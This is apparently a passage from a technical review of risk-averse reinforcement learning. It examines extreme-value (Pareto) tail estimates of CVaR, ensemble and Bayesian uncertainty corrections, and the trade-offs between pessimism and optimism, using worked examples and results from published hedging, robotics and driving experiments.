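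Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, used the Pareto estimate to train policies. At each update, their algorithm, POTPG, simulates a batch of episodes, selects a threshold automatically and calculates the CVaR from the fitted tail. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, simulates the batch again and recalculates the CVaR. The change in CVaR divided by the change in the parameter gives one component of the gradient. Both batches use the same random numbers and threshold, so that the difference in CVaR comes from the parameter change rather than chance.

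POTPG uses the sample CVaR when no threshold gives an acceptable fit, so it can't overcome a tail barrier like the one in the Guarded Maze. Suppose a quarter of episodes share the same worst loss of 32. The algorithm only considers thresholds within about the worst fifth of losses, so every candidate equals 32. No loss exceeds that threshold, which leaves nothing to fit, and POTPG uses the sample CVaR, which gives no gradient.

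The first test drew losses from a generalised Pareto distribution whose scale depended on a single policy parameter, with a best value of 0.4. With 2,000 losses per update and a tail fraction of 0.002, the sample CVaR relied on only four losses. Across 50 runs, POTPG approached the best value faster than a policy gradient based on the sample CVaR, and its advantage grew as ξ increased from 0.4 to 0.8. The conditions were ideal for POTPG because its model of the tail was exactly right.

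The second test involved a financial institution that had sold a call option, which obliges it to pay the buyer if a stock rises above a set price. The institution can hedge (offset) this risk by buying other options, but these are expensive. The policy is a single number, the proportion of one kind of price risk that the institution offsets. Davar and colleagues simulated a million outcomes for each of several proportions and found that the best was about 0.60 at a tail fraction of 0.001.

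In 100 runs, POTPG had much smaller errors than the sample-based method in both the share and the CVaR. The difference was larger with 1,000 simulated paths per update, where the tail contains a single path, than with 10,000. Neither method settled on the best share, which Davar and colleagues attribute to the bias of both estimates in finite samples. The published errors are root-mean-square values, which have no sign, so they don't show whether the agents hedged too much or too little.

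### Neural-network policies

POTPG has to simulate an extra batch for every policy parameter, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of them. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoid this by differentiating the CVaR formula. Each simulated loss depends on the network's parameters, and the estimates of ξ and σ depend on the losses, so automatic differentiation can compute the whole gradient in one pass, with the threshold held fixed. Every loss above the threshold influences the update, not just those in the worst α share.

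For this they estimate the shape from the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses:

$$\hat\xi=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right),\qquad \hat\sigma=\bar Y(1-\hat\xi)$$

Davar and colleagues had used the same method of moments for hedging because they found it more stable than maximum likelihood. Its estimate of ξ can never exceed 1/2, which keeps one extreme loss from making the CVaR estimate extremely large but leads the method to underestimate CVaR when the true ξ is above 1/2. With u = 10, σ = 5, s = 50 and a true ξ of 0.7, the true CVaR is 371, but the CVaR estimate approaches 229 as the agent collects more excesses.

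Pérez Mendoza and Godin also replace negative shape estimates with zero, which makes the CVaR estimate too pessimistic when losses have a finite maximum. If the true ξ were −0.2 in the same example, the largest possible loss would be 35. The true CVaR would be about 25.5, but the estimate would approach 30.5. More data would not remove either error, because both come from the limits on ξ.

Their first experiment again used losses from an exact Pareto distribution, this time with two policy parameters and a tail fraction of 0.01. Each update used 2,000 losses, 20 of them in the tail. The sample-based and Pareto-based methods followed similar paths to the known optimum, so the Pareto model made little difference when the tail contained a reasonable number of losses.

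In the main experiment, a neural network hedges a call option by trading the stock on 63 successive days. The stock starts at 100, and the option pays only if the stock ends above 140, which usually requires one of the market's rare upward jumps. Both policies minimize CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.001, using the same network and training paths.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained each method four times and measured the CVaR on separate validation paths during training. The Pareto-based policy improved faster and varied less between runs for about the first 15 passes through the data. After about 20 passes, the methods' average CVaRs were similar, and they stayed similar until training ended after 50 passes.

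They then compared the final policies on two sets of new paths. The ordinary set contained 100,000 paths from the simulated market. The extreme set contained 3,000 paths from the same market, all with option payoffs in the top 0.1%. The table shows the hedging error, the loss left after hedging.

| Hedging error | Ordinary paths, sample CVaR | Ordinary paths, Pareto tail | Extreme paths, sample CVaR | Extreme paths, Pareto tail |
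|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

In the extreme scenarios, the Pareto-based policy reduced the mean error by 43%, and its errors were also smaller at the median and the 95th percentile. Its average cost on ordinary paths was no higher. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the result does not show an equal reduction in unconditional risk, because the second test includes only extreme scenarios. These make up 0.1% of all paths, so reducing their mean error by 7.46 points lowers the overall mean by less than 0.01.

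The result also does not show that the policy had a better CVaR. The worst 0.1% of hedging errors may not occur on the 0.1% of paths with the highest payoffs, because a policy can also lose heavily by holding too much stock when the price falls. The similar validation CVaRs suggest that the new policy reduced losses in one type of bad scenario but did not make its worst losses much smaller overall.

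A shortage of data may not explain the difference between the policies either. Pérez Mendoza and Godin repeated the training with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths, which put between 50 and 400 paths in the tail. The Pareto-based policy had smaller errors in the extreme scenarios at every sample size, but neither method improved steadily with more data. If noise in the sample CVaR were the main cause, the difference should shrink as the tail sample grows. The Pareto model may instead lead to a different policy because it fits a smooth curve to the tail and lets many more losses influence the gradient.

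### Critics with a Pareto tail

A distributional critic can use the same model for the tail, the part of its distribution that it learns least well. EVAC, the extreme-value critic of NS and colleagues, keeps the usual quantile outputs and adds a scale and a shape parameter for the Pareto tail at each state and action. It constructs training targets by drawing from its quantiles with probability 0.96 and from the fitted tail otherwise, then trains its quantiles on these targets with the quantile loss.

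However, EVAC fits the Pareto tail to the critic's own extreme quantiles, not to observed losses. The fit can smooth noisy quantiles, but it adds no evidence about events the critic has missed, so it cannot restore a disaster if repeated backups have removed it from those quantiles.

NS and colleagues tested EVAC on simulated robots that are penalized with probability 0.05 whenever they exceed a limit on speed or tilt. In HalfCheetah, a running task, EVAC exceeded the limit in 2.9% of steps, compared with 17% to 41% for three critics without a Pareto tail. Its mean reward was 1,502, close to the best alternative's 1,522, and its CVaR was slightly better. In Walker2d, a walking task, its mean reward was only 173, compared with 588 for the best alternative. EVAC had the best CVaR in both tasks, so neither result is a sign of overreaction.

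A version of HalfCheetah with continuously varying penalties gave a different result. The table shows returns, so higher values are better.

| Method | Steps above the speed limit | Mean reward | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAC | 0.9% | 1,301 | 116 |
| RAAC-DDPG | 1.7% | 1,658 | 166 |
| D-SAC | 12.2% | 1,912 | 210 |
| RAAC-TD3 | 48.6% | 1,791 | 125 |

EVAC broke the limit least often, so it would look like the best agent if only violations were counted, but it had the lowest mean reward and the lowest CVaR. This is what overreaction would look like, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the paper defines CVaR through the critic's predicted distribution, and errors in that prediction could affect the scores.

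EVAC also depends heavily on its threshold. When the Pareto tail covered the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the worst 4%, the share of steps above the speed limit rose from 2.9% to 35%, and the mean reward fell from 1,502 to 947. The reported CVaR improved from 157 to 184, though with wide variation between agents. A designer's choice of threshold could therefore depend on which measure they used.

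Evidence about the accuracy of the learned distributions is more favourable. NS and colleagues compared each critic's predictions with the returns its policy produced. In HalfCheetah, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 14.9 for EVAC and 37.6 for the next best critic. EVAC also did best in the other two tasks. But each critic predicted the returns of its own policy, and a policy that rarely risks a penalty has less varied returns, which are easier to predict.

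*EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar critic to option hedging. The critic models the worst 5% of outcomes with a Pareto tail and restricts ξ to between 0 and 1, which keeps the CVaR finite but assumes that losses have no upper limit. In simulations with high volatility (large price movements), the agent had smaller tail losses than one with an ordinary quantile critic. When both agents optimized CVaR at α = 0.01, the loss exceeded in 1% of scenarios was 13.00 with the Pareto tail and 14.58 without it, though the mean loss was slightly higher (5.35 compared with 5.25). At α = 0.05, both the mean loss and the tail loss were lower with the Pareto tail.

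At low and medium volatility, the two agents performed about equally, though the one with the ordinary critic did slightly better at two settings. As volatility rose, the agent with the Pareto tail hedged less and saved on costs. It still had smaller tail losses, so in this case modelling the tail did not lead to extra avoidance. Malekzadeh and colleagues chose the 5% threshold because it performed well in several test scenarios, so the results may be weaker in new scenarios.

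The training formula in *EX-DRL* could nevertheless cause a pessimistic error. As printed, it gives the Pareto samples as much total weight as all the other samples, although they represent only 5% of outcomes. A critic that minimized this loss exactly would place its 5% quantile where the 0.5% quantile should be. Weighting the two groups by their true probabilities would correct this error, but adding more data would not.

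Pareto tails also appear in methods that maximize reward while limiting a separate cost. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) require an extreme quantile of the cost to stay below a limit. They report competitive rewards and far fewer violations during training. They note that a single extreme value can strongly influence a fit based on few samples, so they add episodes from earlier policies to the data.

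To adjust for the change in policy, they multiply each old cost by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the old one's. This can preserve the average cost but not the shape of the tail. A cost of 40 with a ratio of 2 becomes 80, even if no episode cost that much, and the fitted tail may then look too dangerous. Giving the original cost of 40 twice the weight would avoid this. They also set the threshold at the average cost, which is much lower than the theorem behind the Pareto model requires.

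### Disasters that ordinary losses do not predict

Extrapolation works when extreme losses come from the same process as moderate ones. A large fall in a stock price, for example, is often a bigger version of a moderate one. But in the running example, the disaster is a separate event. The risky action's ordinary losses are all 0, so they contain no information about whether a loss of 100 is possible or how likely it is.

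A fitted tail can still miss the disaster when the ordinary losses vary. Suppose they are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the disaster still occurs with probability 0.001. At a tail fraction of 0.001, the true CVaR is 100. But 37% of batches of 1,000 episodes contain no disaster. A Pareto tail fitted to the worst 10% of losses in such a batch gives a CVaR of about 3.3, which is almost exactly the CVaR of the normal distribution alone, and nothing in the fit indicates that a larger loss is possible.

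If the batch contains one disaster, the method of moments gives a ξ of about 0.49 and a CVaR of about 28, while the sample CVaR is 100, the correct value. The fitted CVaR is too low because the fitted distribution spreads the single disaster over a range of intermediate losses that never occur. A goodness-of-fit test would probably reject the Pareto model here, and the agent would then fall back on the sample CVaR and its sampling noise.

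The successful experiments avoided this problem because their bad events were common compared with the tail fraction. In the market that Pérez Mendoza and Godin simulated, about 2.5% of paths contain a jump, which is 25 times the tail fraction of 0.001. Even their smallest training set included more than 1,200 paths with a jump. The agent had to estimate how large jump losses could become, but it did not have to infer from calm markets that jumps exist.

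## Corrections that account for uncertainty about the tail

A distributional critic can give the same CVaR after 100 tries of an action as after 100,000. In the running example, one disaster in 100 tries and 1,000 disasters in 100,000 tries both give an estimate of −20 (in returns, so lower is worse). The first estimate could easily be wrong and the second almost certainly isn't, but the critic's output doesn't distinguish them. An agent that could tell them apart might discount the first, or collect more data before acting on it.

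### What an ensemble adds

In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty by training an ensemble of critics with different random starting weights. With ample data, the critics converge towards the same answer, so disagreement suggests that data are scarce.

They build on a formula by Clements and colleagues that splits the variance of all the critics' outputs into two parts. If θ is the output of one critic at one quantile level, then

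$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta)=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{levels}}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\text{critics}}(\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{levels}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{critics}}(\theta)\big]$$

The first part is the spread of the average distribution, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between critics, averaged over all quantile levels, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Averaging the variance between critics over all levels can hide disagreement about rare disasters. Suppose two critics have 200 outputs each and differ only in the lowest one, which is −100 for one critic and 0 for the other. The variance between them is 2,500 at that level but averages only 12.5 over all levels, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5. Their CVaRs at α = 0.05, which average the lowest 10 outputs, differ by 10. A CVaR agent therefore needs to measure disagreement within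 the tail.

### Confidence bounds on CVaR

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, do this in their method COX-Q. For each quantile level, the agent computes the mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ of the critics' outputs. It shifts the mean by a multiple β of the standard deviation, then averages over the K levels in the tail. For returns, the bounds are

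$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\pm}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\big(\hat\mu_m\pm\beta\,\hat\sigma_m\big)$$

The plus sign gives an optimistic bound and the minus sign a pessimistic one. COX-Q applies the formula to costs, so its tail is at the upper end and subtraction is the optimistic direction. (The printed version divides by the total number of outputs instead of K, which would make the result much too small.)

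Suppose the agent has seen one disaster in 100 tries and trains each of five critics on a random resample of those tries. A resample has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, a 37% chance of containing one, and otherwise contains more. Say two critics get no disaster, two get one and the fifth gets two. If each critic has 200 outputs, their CVaRs are 0, 0, −20, −20 and −40.

| Outputs in the tail | Critics with −100 | Mean | Standard deviation |
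|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest two | 3 of 5 | −60 | 49 |
| Next two | 1 of 5 | −20 | 40 |
| Other six | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

The ten outputs have a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 17.8. With β = 1, the pessimistic bound is about −34 and the optimistic bound is about +2, which is higher than any return the action can produce. Using a standard deviation assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely, which describes rare disasters poorly. The outcome also depends on β, because the optimistic bound favours the risky action over the safe one (CVaR −5) only if β is above about 0.62, and the data do not determine the right value.

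Like the bootstrap correction, the bounds fail completely if the 100 tries contain no disaster, because well-trained critics then all predict a CVaR of 0, which makes both bounds 0. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add a term for the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and its training target, because critics can all make the same wrong prediction. This term responds to a disaster only once it is in the data.

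COX-Q trains every critic in its ensemble on the pooled outputs of all the critics. Li and colleagues warn that this may make the critics' estimates too similar for actions unlike those in the data. They say the method's main limitation is the reliability of its uncertainty estimate.

### A prior for the probability of disaster

A Bayesian agent can represent uncertainty about a disaster it has never seen. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes its beliefs before it has any data, and updates this with each try. A convenient prior for the probability of disaster is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which acts like a record of a earlier disasters and b earlier harmless tries. After k disasters in n tries, the average estimate of the probability is

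$$\hat p=\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

In the running example, the CVaR is −2,000 times the probability of disaster, as long as that probability is at most 0.05. The table shows the result for two priors. Beta(1, 999) carries as much weight as 1,000 episodes of data and has the correct mean, 0.001. Beta(0.5, 0.5), which statisticians often use to express ignorance, carries as much weight as one episode. The bounds are the CVaRs at the 95th and 5th percentiles of the agent's posterior for the probability of disaster.

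| Prior | Disasters in 100 tries | CVaR from the average probability | Pessimistic bound | Optimistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 999) | 0 | −1.8 | −5.4 | −0.1 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 1 | −3.6 | −8.6 | −0.6 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −9.9 | −38 | −0.04 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −29.7 | −77 | −3.5 |

With the strong prior, one disaster moves the average estimate only to −3.6, so the agent rightly keeps the risky action. The plain estimate of −20 would make it switch. With the prior, the agent switches only after two disasters in 100 tries, which lowers the probability of switching from 9.5% to about 0.5%.

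The weak prior makes the problem worse. After one disaster, the estimate is about −30, which is lower than the plain estimate. After 100 harmless tries it is about −10, so the agent abandons the risky action. The agent would need 200 harmless tries to prefer that action, but its estimate before the first try is −100, so it will never try it if it follows its estimates. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives −19.6 after 100 harmless tries.

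These priors are weak because data soon outweigh them, but they start from an average disaster probability of one half, which nobody who knows that disasters are rare would believe. The strong prior works well because someone has already set it to the right probability, perhaps from records of similar systems. If the prior were Beta(10, 990), which is equally strong but puts the probability at 0.01, the agent would need about 5,000 tries, with disasters occurring at the true rate, to correct it.

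A strong prior that sets the probability too low can also delay justified caution. If the true probability were 0.01, the safe action would be better, but an agent with a Beta(1, 999) prior would still choose the risky action after 74% of batches of 100 tries, compared with 37% for the plain estimate.

In every row of the table, an agent picks the safe action if it uses the pessimistic bound and the risky action if it uses the optimistic bound, so the direction of the correction affects the choice even more than the prior does.

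### Pessimism when the agent cannot collect data

Pessimism makes most sense in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset. If it overestimates an action that the data hardly cover, it adopts that action and can't correct the estimate by trying the action during training. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to the estimates for earlier states.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues observe that CVaR already provides some pessimism. It equals the lowest mean return over all distributions that multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/α. At α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the risky action's CVaR of −2 is what its mean return would be if disasters were 20 times as common. Maximizing CVaR therefore protects an agent against some errors in the mean. But this protection does not depend on how much data the agent has, and it does not cover a disaster missing from the dataset, because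 multiplying an estimated probability of zero by 20 still gives zero.

The offline method, O-RAAC, therefore adds a second safeguard. A separate network learns to imitate the actions in the dataset, and the agent can adjust those actions only slightly. The table shows returns for simulated robots trained on data from moderately skilled policies, with α = 0.1. The robots could receive a random penalty whenever they ran too fast or tilted too far.

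| Robot | O-RAAC: CVaR | O-RAAC: mean | Risk-neutral version: CVaR | Risk-neutral version: mean | O-RAAC without imitation: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 214 | 331 | 66 | 341 | −55 |
| Walker | 751 | 1,282 | 31 | 308 | 55 |
| Hopper | 1,416 | 1,482 | 1,008 | 1,098 | 71 |

Caution hardly lowered mean return, and in two tasks the cautious robots had a much higher mean, partly because they fell over later. The method failed in all three tasks without imitation, so it needed to stay close to the data. However, the penalty occurred with probability 0.1 at every risky step, and much of the data came from risky states. The experiment therefore shows that a cautious offline agent can avoid dangers that appear in its data without overreacting, but it doesn't test how the agent handles dangers missing from the data.

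In Half-Cheetah, an agent trained on the worst 25% of returns reached a CVaR of 252 at α = 0.1, compared with 214 for an agent trained on the worst 10%. The second agent had therefore not found the best policy for its own objective, which suggests that the smaller tail was harder to learn. In Walker and Hopper, however, training on the worst 10% gave the better result.

### How pessimism adds avoidance

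An agent that can still collect data has less reason to be pessimistic, because it can correct an optimistic error by trying the action. Pessimism keeps the agent away from actions it knows little about, which strengthens the avoidance loop that starts with a few bad samples. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) makes this argument about critics in general, holding that high epistemic uncertainty should not lower an action's estimated value because the agent should explore such actions.

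Pooling the outputs of an ensemble can make an agent much more pessimistic. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) describes a method by Stachowicz and Levine (2024) that applies CVaR to an ensemble of distributional critics, so that both random returns and disagreement between critics affect the agent. For example, five critics might predict returns of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −12, each with certainty, for an action that always gives the same return. The average of their CVaRs is −2. But if the agent pools their outputs and takes the worst 5%, only the lowest prediction counts, and the CVaR is −12. The agent would then choose a certain −5 over this action.

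This may be what a designer wants on a real road, where the pessimistic critic could be right. The adjustment also shrinks as data accumulate and the critics converge, but only if the agent keeps taking the action or someone else supplies the data.

Taking the lowest estimate in an ensemble is even more pessimistic. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) compared two ways of combining estimates from three pairs of reward critics. Averaging the lower estimate from each pair worked, but when they used the lowest of all six, the agent's performance on a simulated walking robot stayed near its starting level throughout training. They attribute this to excessive pessimism. These critics predicted mean reward, so the result shows that strong pessimism can stop learning but does not measure its effect on CVaR.

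Özalp's own method still uses pessimism, but bases it on aleatoric uncertainty. It lowers each estimate by a multiple of the standard deviation of the one-step target. This penalty was meant to correct overestimated means, and Özalp reports that it also leads to risk-averse behaviour. The penalty can be too large for a CVaR agent. The risky action's return has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so subtracting two standard deviations from its mean gives −6.4, below the safe action's −5. More data would not change this, because the standard deviation reflects real randomness in the return.

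Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *DVPO*, found that using worst-case estimates to train language models with noisy rewards had mixed results. A model trained on science questions with worst-case targets averaged 60.7% on mathematics tests, compared with 63.3% for one trained with the ordinary algorithm, PPO. It did slightly better on the science tests, scoring 3.6% compared with 2.8%. The bad values came partly from errors in the reward signal, so the comparison is weak evidence about how an agent should treat real disasters.

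### Optimism and its cost

An optimistic agent, as in the exploration method of Keramati and colleagues, collects the data that would correct a pessimistic error. In the running example, the agent keeps trying the risky action after its first disaster, even with the weak prior.

The drawback is more disasters when the action really is bad. Suppose the true probability is again 0.01, and a disaster happens on every hundredth try. The table shows how many disasters the agent suffers before it switches to the safe action.

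| Estimate the agent uses | Disasters before it switches |
|---|---|
| Plain sample CVaR | 1 |
| Optimistic bound, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| Optimistic bound, Beta(1, 999) | 8 |
| Optimistic bound from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality | about 330 |

The last bound assumes nothing about how common disasters are, and an agent using it needs nearly 33,000 tries to rule out that the risky action is better. Taking the risky action that many times may be acceptable in a simulator but usually isn't on a real robot.

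COX-Q tries to limit the exposure. The agent learns one policy for deployment and collects data with a more exploratory version of it. The exploratory version shifts its actions towards a higher optimistic estimate of reward when the predicted cost is within the limit. If the predicted cost exceeds the limit, it looks for a shift that also lowers the optimistic estimate of cost.

The agent then chooses how far to move. If the cost limit is 5, the predicted mean cost is 4, and the cost would rise by 2 for each unit of movement, the agent moves at most half a unit. It also reduces the largest allowed step when recent costs exceed the limit. These safeguards rely on the cost critic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not control the cost effectively early in training, when the critic's estimates are poor.

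In tests where simulated robots had to stay below a speed limit, COX-Q kept training costs near or below the cost limit across 10 random seeds. In navigation tasks with rare costs, its exploration strategy made little difference. The critics underestimated the cost early in training, and the agent exceeded the cost limit. Li and colleagues conclude that this optimistic error, rather than the exploration strategy, is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

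They also tested driving in traffic with a cost limit close to zero. The table compares COX-Q with two other methods. CAL uses conservative cost estimates without optimistic exploration. ORAC, the method from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration. In this test, ORAC used the same kind of critics as COX-Q. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

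| Scenario | Method | Collisions in 2,000 tests | Timeouts in 2,000 tests | Collisions and road departures in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 186 | 1 | 1,544 |
| Overtaking | ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | CAL | 23 | 1 | 739 |
| Intersection | ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 17 | 1,675 |
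| T-junction | ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

ORAC failed to finish 44% of its overtaking tests, while COX-Q had no timeouts and almost the same number of collisions. ORAC explored optimistically but still avoided overtaking more than safety required. Optimistic exploration collects data about risky actions, but if the data consist mostly of crashes, the agent can learn to stay back. COX-Q had 7% to 52% more unsafe events in training than CAL, but fewer collisions in testing. Each method had only one training run, so another random seed could change these differences considerably. The limit also applied to mean cost, not to its CVaR.

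### What truncation discards

COX-Q's critics use truncation, a cruder form of pessimism taken from the truncated quantile critics of Kuznetsov and colleagues. The agent pools and sorts the outputs of all its critics, drops the highest for rewards or the lowest for costs, and uses the rest as a training target. Dropping the most favourable outputs offsets the agent's tendency to choose actions that its critics overrate.

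Some of the discarded outputs are errors, but others represent real good outcomes, and removing those makes bad outcomes a larger share of what remains. If the agent drops the best 10% of the risky action's returns, the probability of disaster rises from 0.001 to 0.0011 and the CVaR falls from −2 to −2.2. A single change of this size is harmless, but bootstrapping repeats it at every step. If the outcome arrives nine steps after the choice, the estimated probability grows to 0.0026 and the CVaR falls to −5.2, even if the critics are otherwise exact. The agent then prefers the safe action, and no amount of data would correct the error.

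Li and colleagues turned truncation off in the navigation tasks, because discarding too many outputs can slow learning when both the reward for reaching the goal and the costs are rare. A rare success lies among the highest outputs, which truncation discards. In the speed-limit tasks, they say truncation helped keep test costs far below the limit. They count this as an advantage, but an agent whose objective permits some cost may be giving up reward by incurring almost none.

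Dropping the lowest 1% of returns instead would remove the disaster from the running example altogether, and the estimated CVaR would be 0.

### Using disagreement only during training

BCPPO, the method of Hou and colleagues, maximizes reward under a limit on mean cost rather than on CVaR. It trains five ordinary critics to predict that cost. When the agent updates its policy, it adds a small penalty to actions on which the critics disagree. The agent does not use the penalty to train the critics, and it keeps only the policy after training.

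The penalty comes from an option-pricing formula and simplifies to 0.0145 times the standard deviation of the five critics' predictions. Each critic predicts only a mean, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about average cost, not about the tail. The penalty also has no effect while the mean cost is well within its limit, because the agent then ignores the cost term. In Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost term was active in only 0.1% of logged updates.

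Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement among critics indicates missing data. For 15 trained policies, they removed one region of the data and retrained the critics. As a control, they removed the same amount of data without targeting a region. They scored how well disagreement identified the missing region, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Targeted removal raised this score by 0.17 in one comparison and 0.10 in another. The critics therefore disagreed more where they lacked data, though the effect was moderate.

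The main experiment compared seven methods on five tasks with five random seeds each. The cost included an artificial spike that occurred when the robot's observations became unusually large. Two of the tasks show how much the results varied:

| Method | Push1: return | Push1: CVaR of cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 0.72 | 0.198 | 773 | 0.013 |
| CPPO (sampled CVaR) | 0.19 | 0.284 | 607 | 0.009 |
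| QR PPO (quantile critic) | 0.32 | 0.282 | 533 | 0.011 |
| PPOLag (mean cost only) | 0.41 | 1.332 | 3,498 | 0.099 |
| WCSAC (normal distribution) | −2.25 | 1.078 | 3,129 | 0.016 |

In Push1, a navigation task, BCPPO had the highest return and the lowest tail cost of all seven methods. In Hopper, a hopping robot, WCSAC's return was four times BCPPO's, and its tail cost was only slightly higher. BCPPO looks too cautious in Hopper, but its disagreement penalty is unlikely to be the cause. CPPO and QR PPO, which have no such penalty, had even lower returns there, and removing the penalty from BCPPO lowered its average return and raised its average tail cost.

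Removing the penalty had inconsistent effects elsewhere. With the penalty, BCPPO had a higher return in one navigation task and a lower tail cost in another. Reversing the penalty's sign, so that the agent sought out disagreement, raised the tail cost in the navigation tasks and had little effect in Hopper. This supports mild pessimism over optimism in the navigation tasks, but the evidence is weak. Each policy had only 20 test episodes, so its CVaR was the cost of its worst episode, and only three of the 30 comparisons with other methods had 95% intervals that favoured BCPPO on both measures.

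### Adding noise to the critic's weights

Another way to represent uncertainty is to add random noise to every update of a critic's weights. With suitable noise, the weights keep moving among values that fit the data about equally well, and they approximate draws from the Bayesian distribution of plausible critics. Keswani and colleagues used a version of this technique, called Langevin dynamics, for their reward critics and found that it raised returns.

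When Keswani and colleagues applied the noisy optimiser to the cost critic, an implicit quantile network, learning became less stable. The walking robot's returns fluctuated more and it was not consistently safe late in training, while the running robot's cost oscillated more and converged more slowly. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts the precise updates needed to learn tail quantiles, but they show these results only as curves and do not report a direct measurement of the quantile errors. Their final method uses a single cost critic with an ordinary optimiser, so it does not estimate uncertainty about the tail, which is where a CVaR agent most needs such an estimate.

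The method instead reduces its exposure to critic errors by adjusting the weight of its safety penalty according to the sample CVaR of recent episode costs, not the critic's prediction. A critic that underestimates the tail therefore can't relax the penalty, although the sample CVaR is itself noisy. Keswani and colleagues reduce that noise by using a tail fraction of 0.5, which makes their agent only mildly risk-averse.

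They also prove that the error in the critic's CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error of its quantiles. An agent could subtract this bound from the critic's estimate as a safety margin. In the running example, a critic that misses the disaster has δ = 3.2, so the margin at α = 0.05 is 14 points, seven times the actual error of 2. The risky action's estimated CVaR would fall from 0 to −14, and the agent would wrongly reject it.

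Keswani and colleagues omit the margin because δ is unknown and the critic's training loss became small. But that loss compares the critic with its own bootstrapped targets. The critic can match those targets almost perfectly even after repeated backups have removed a rare disaster from its estimates.

Their agent had the lowest average cost in seven of ten tasks, including one tie. In one of these, a swimming robot, it earned a reward of 13.1 with an average cost of 2.4, while a competing method earned 21.2 with an average cost of 15.4. The cautious agent had to keep its CVaR below 25, so its lower reward and very low cost could be a sign of overreaction. But the competitor may have broken that limit, because an average cost of 15.4 is compatible with a CVaR of up to 30.8 at this tail fraction.
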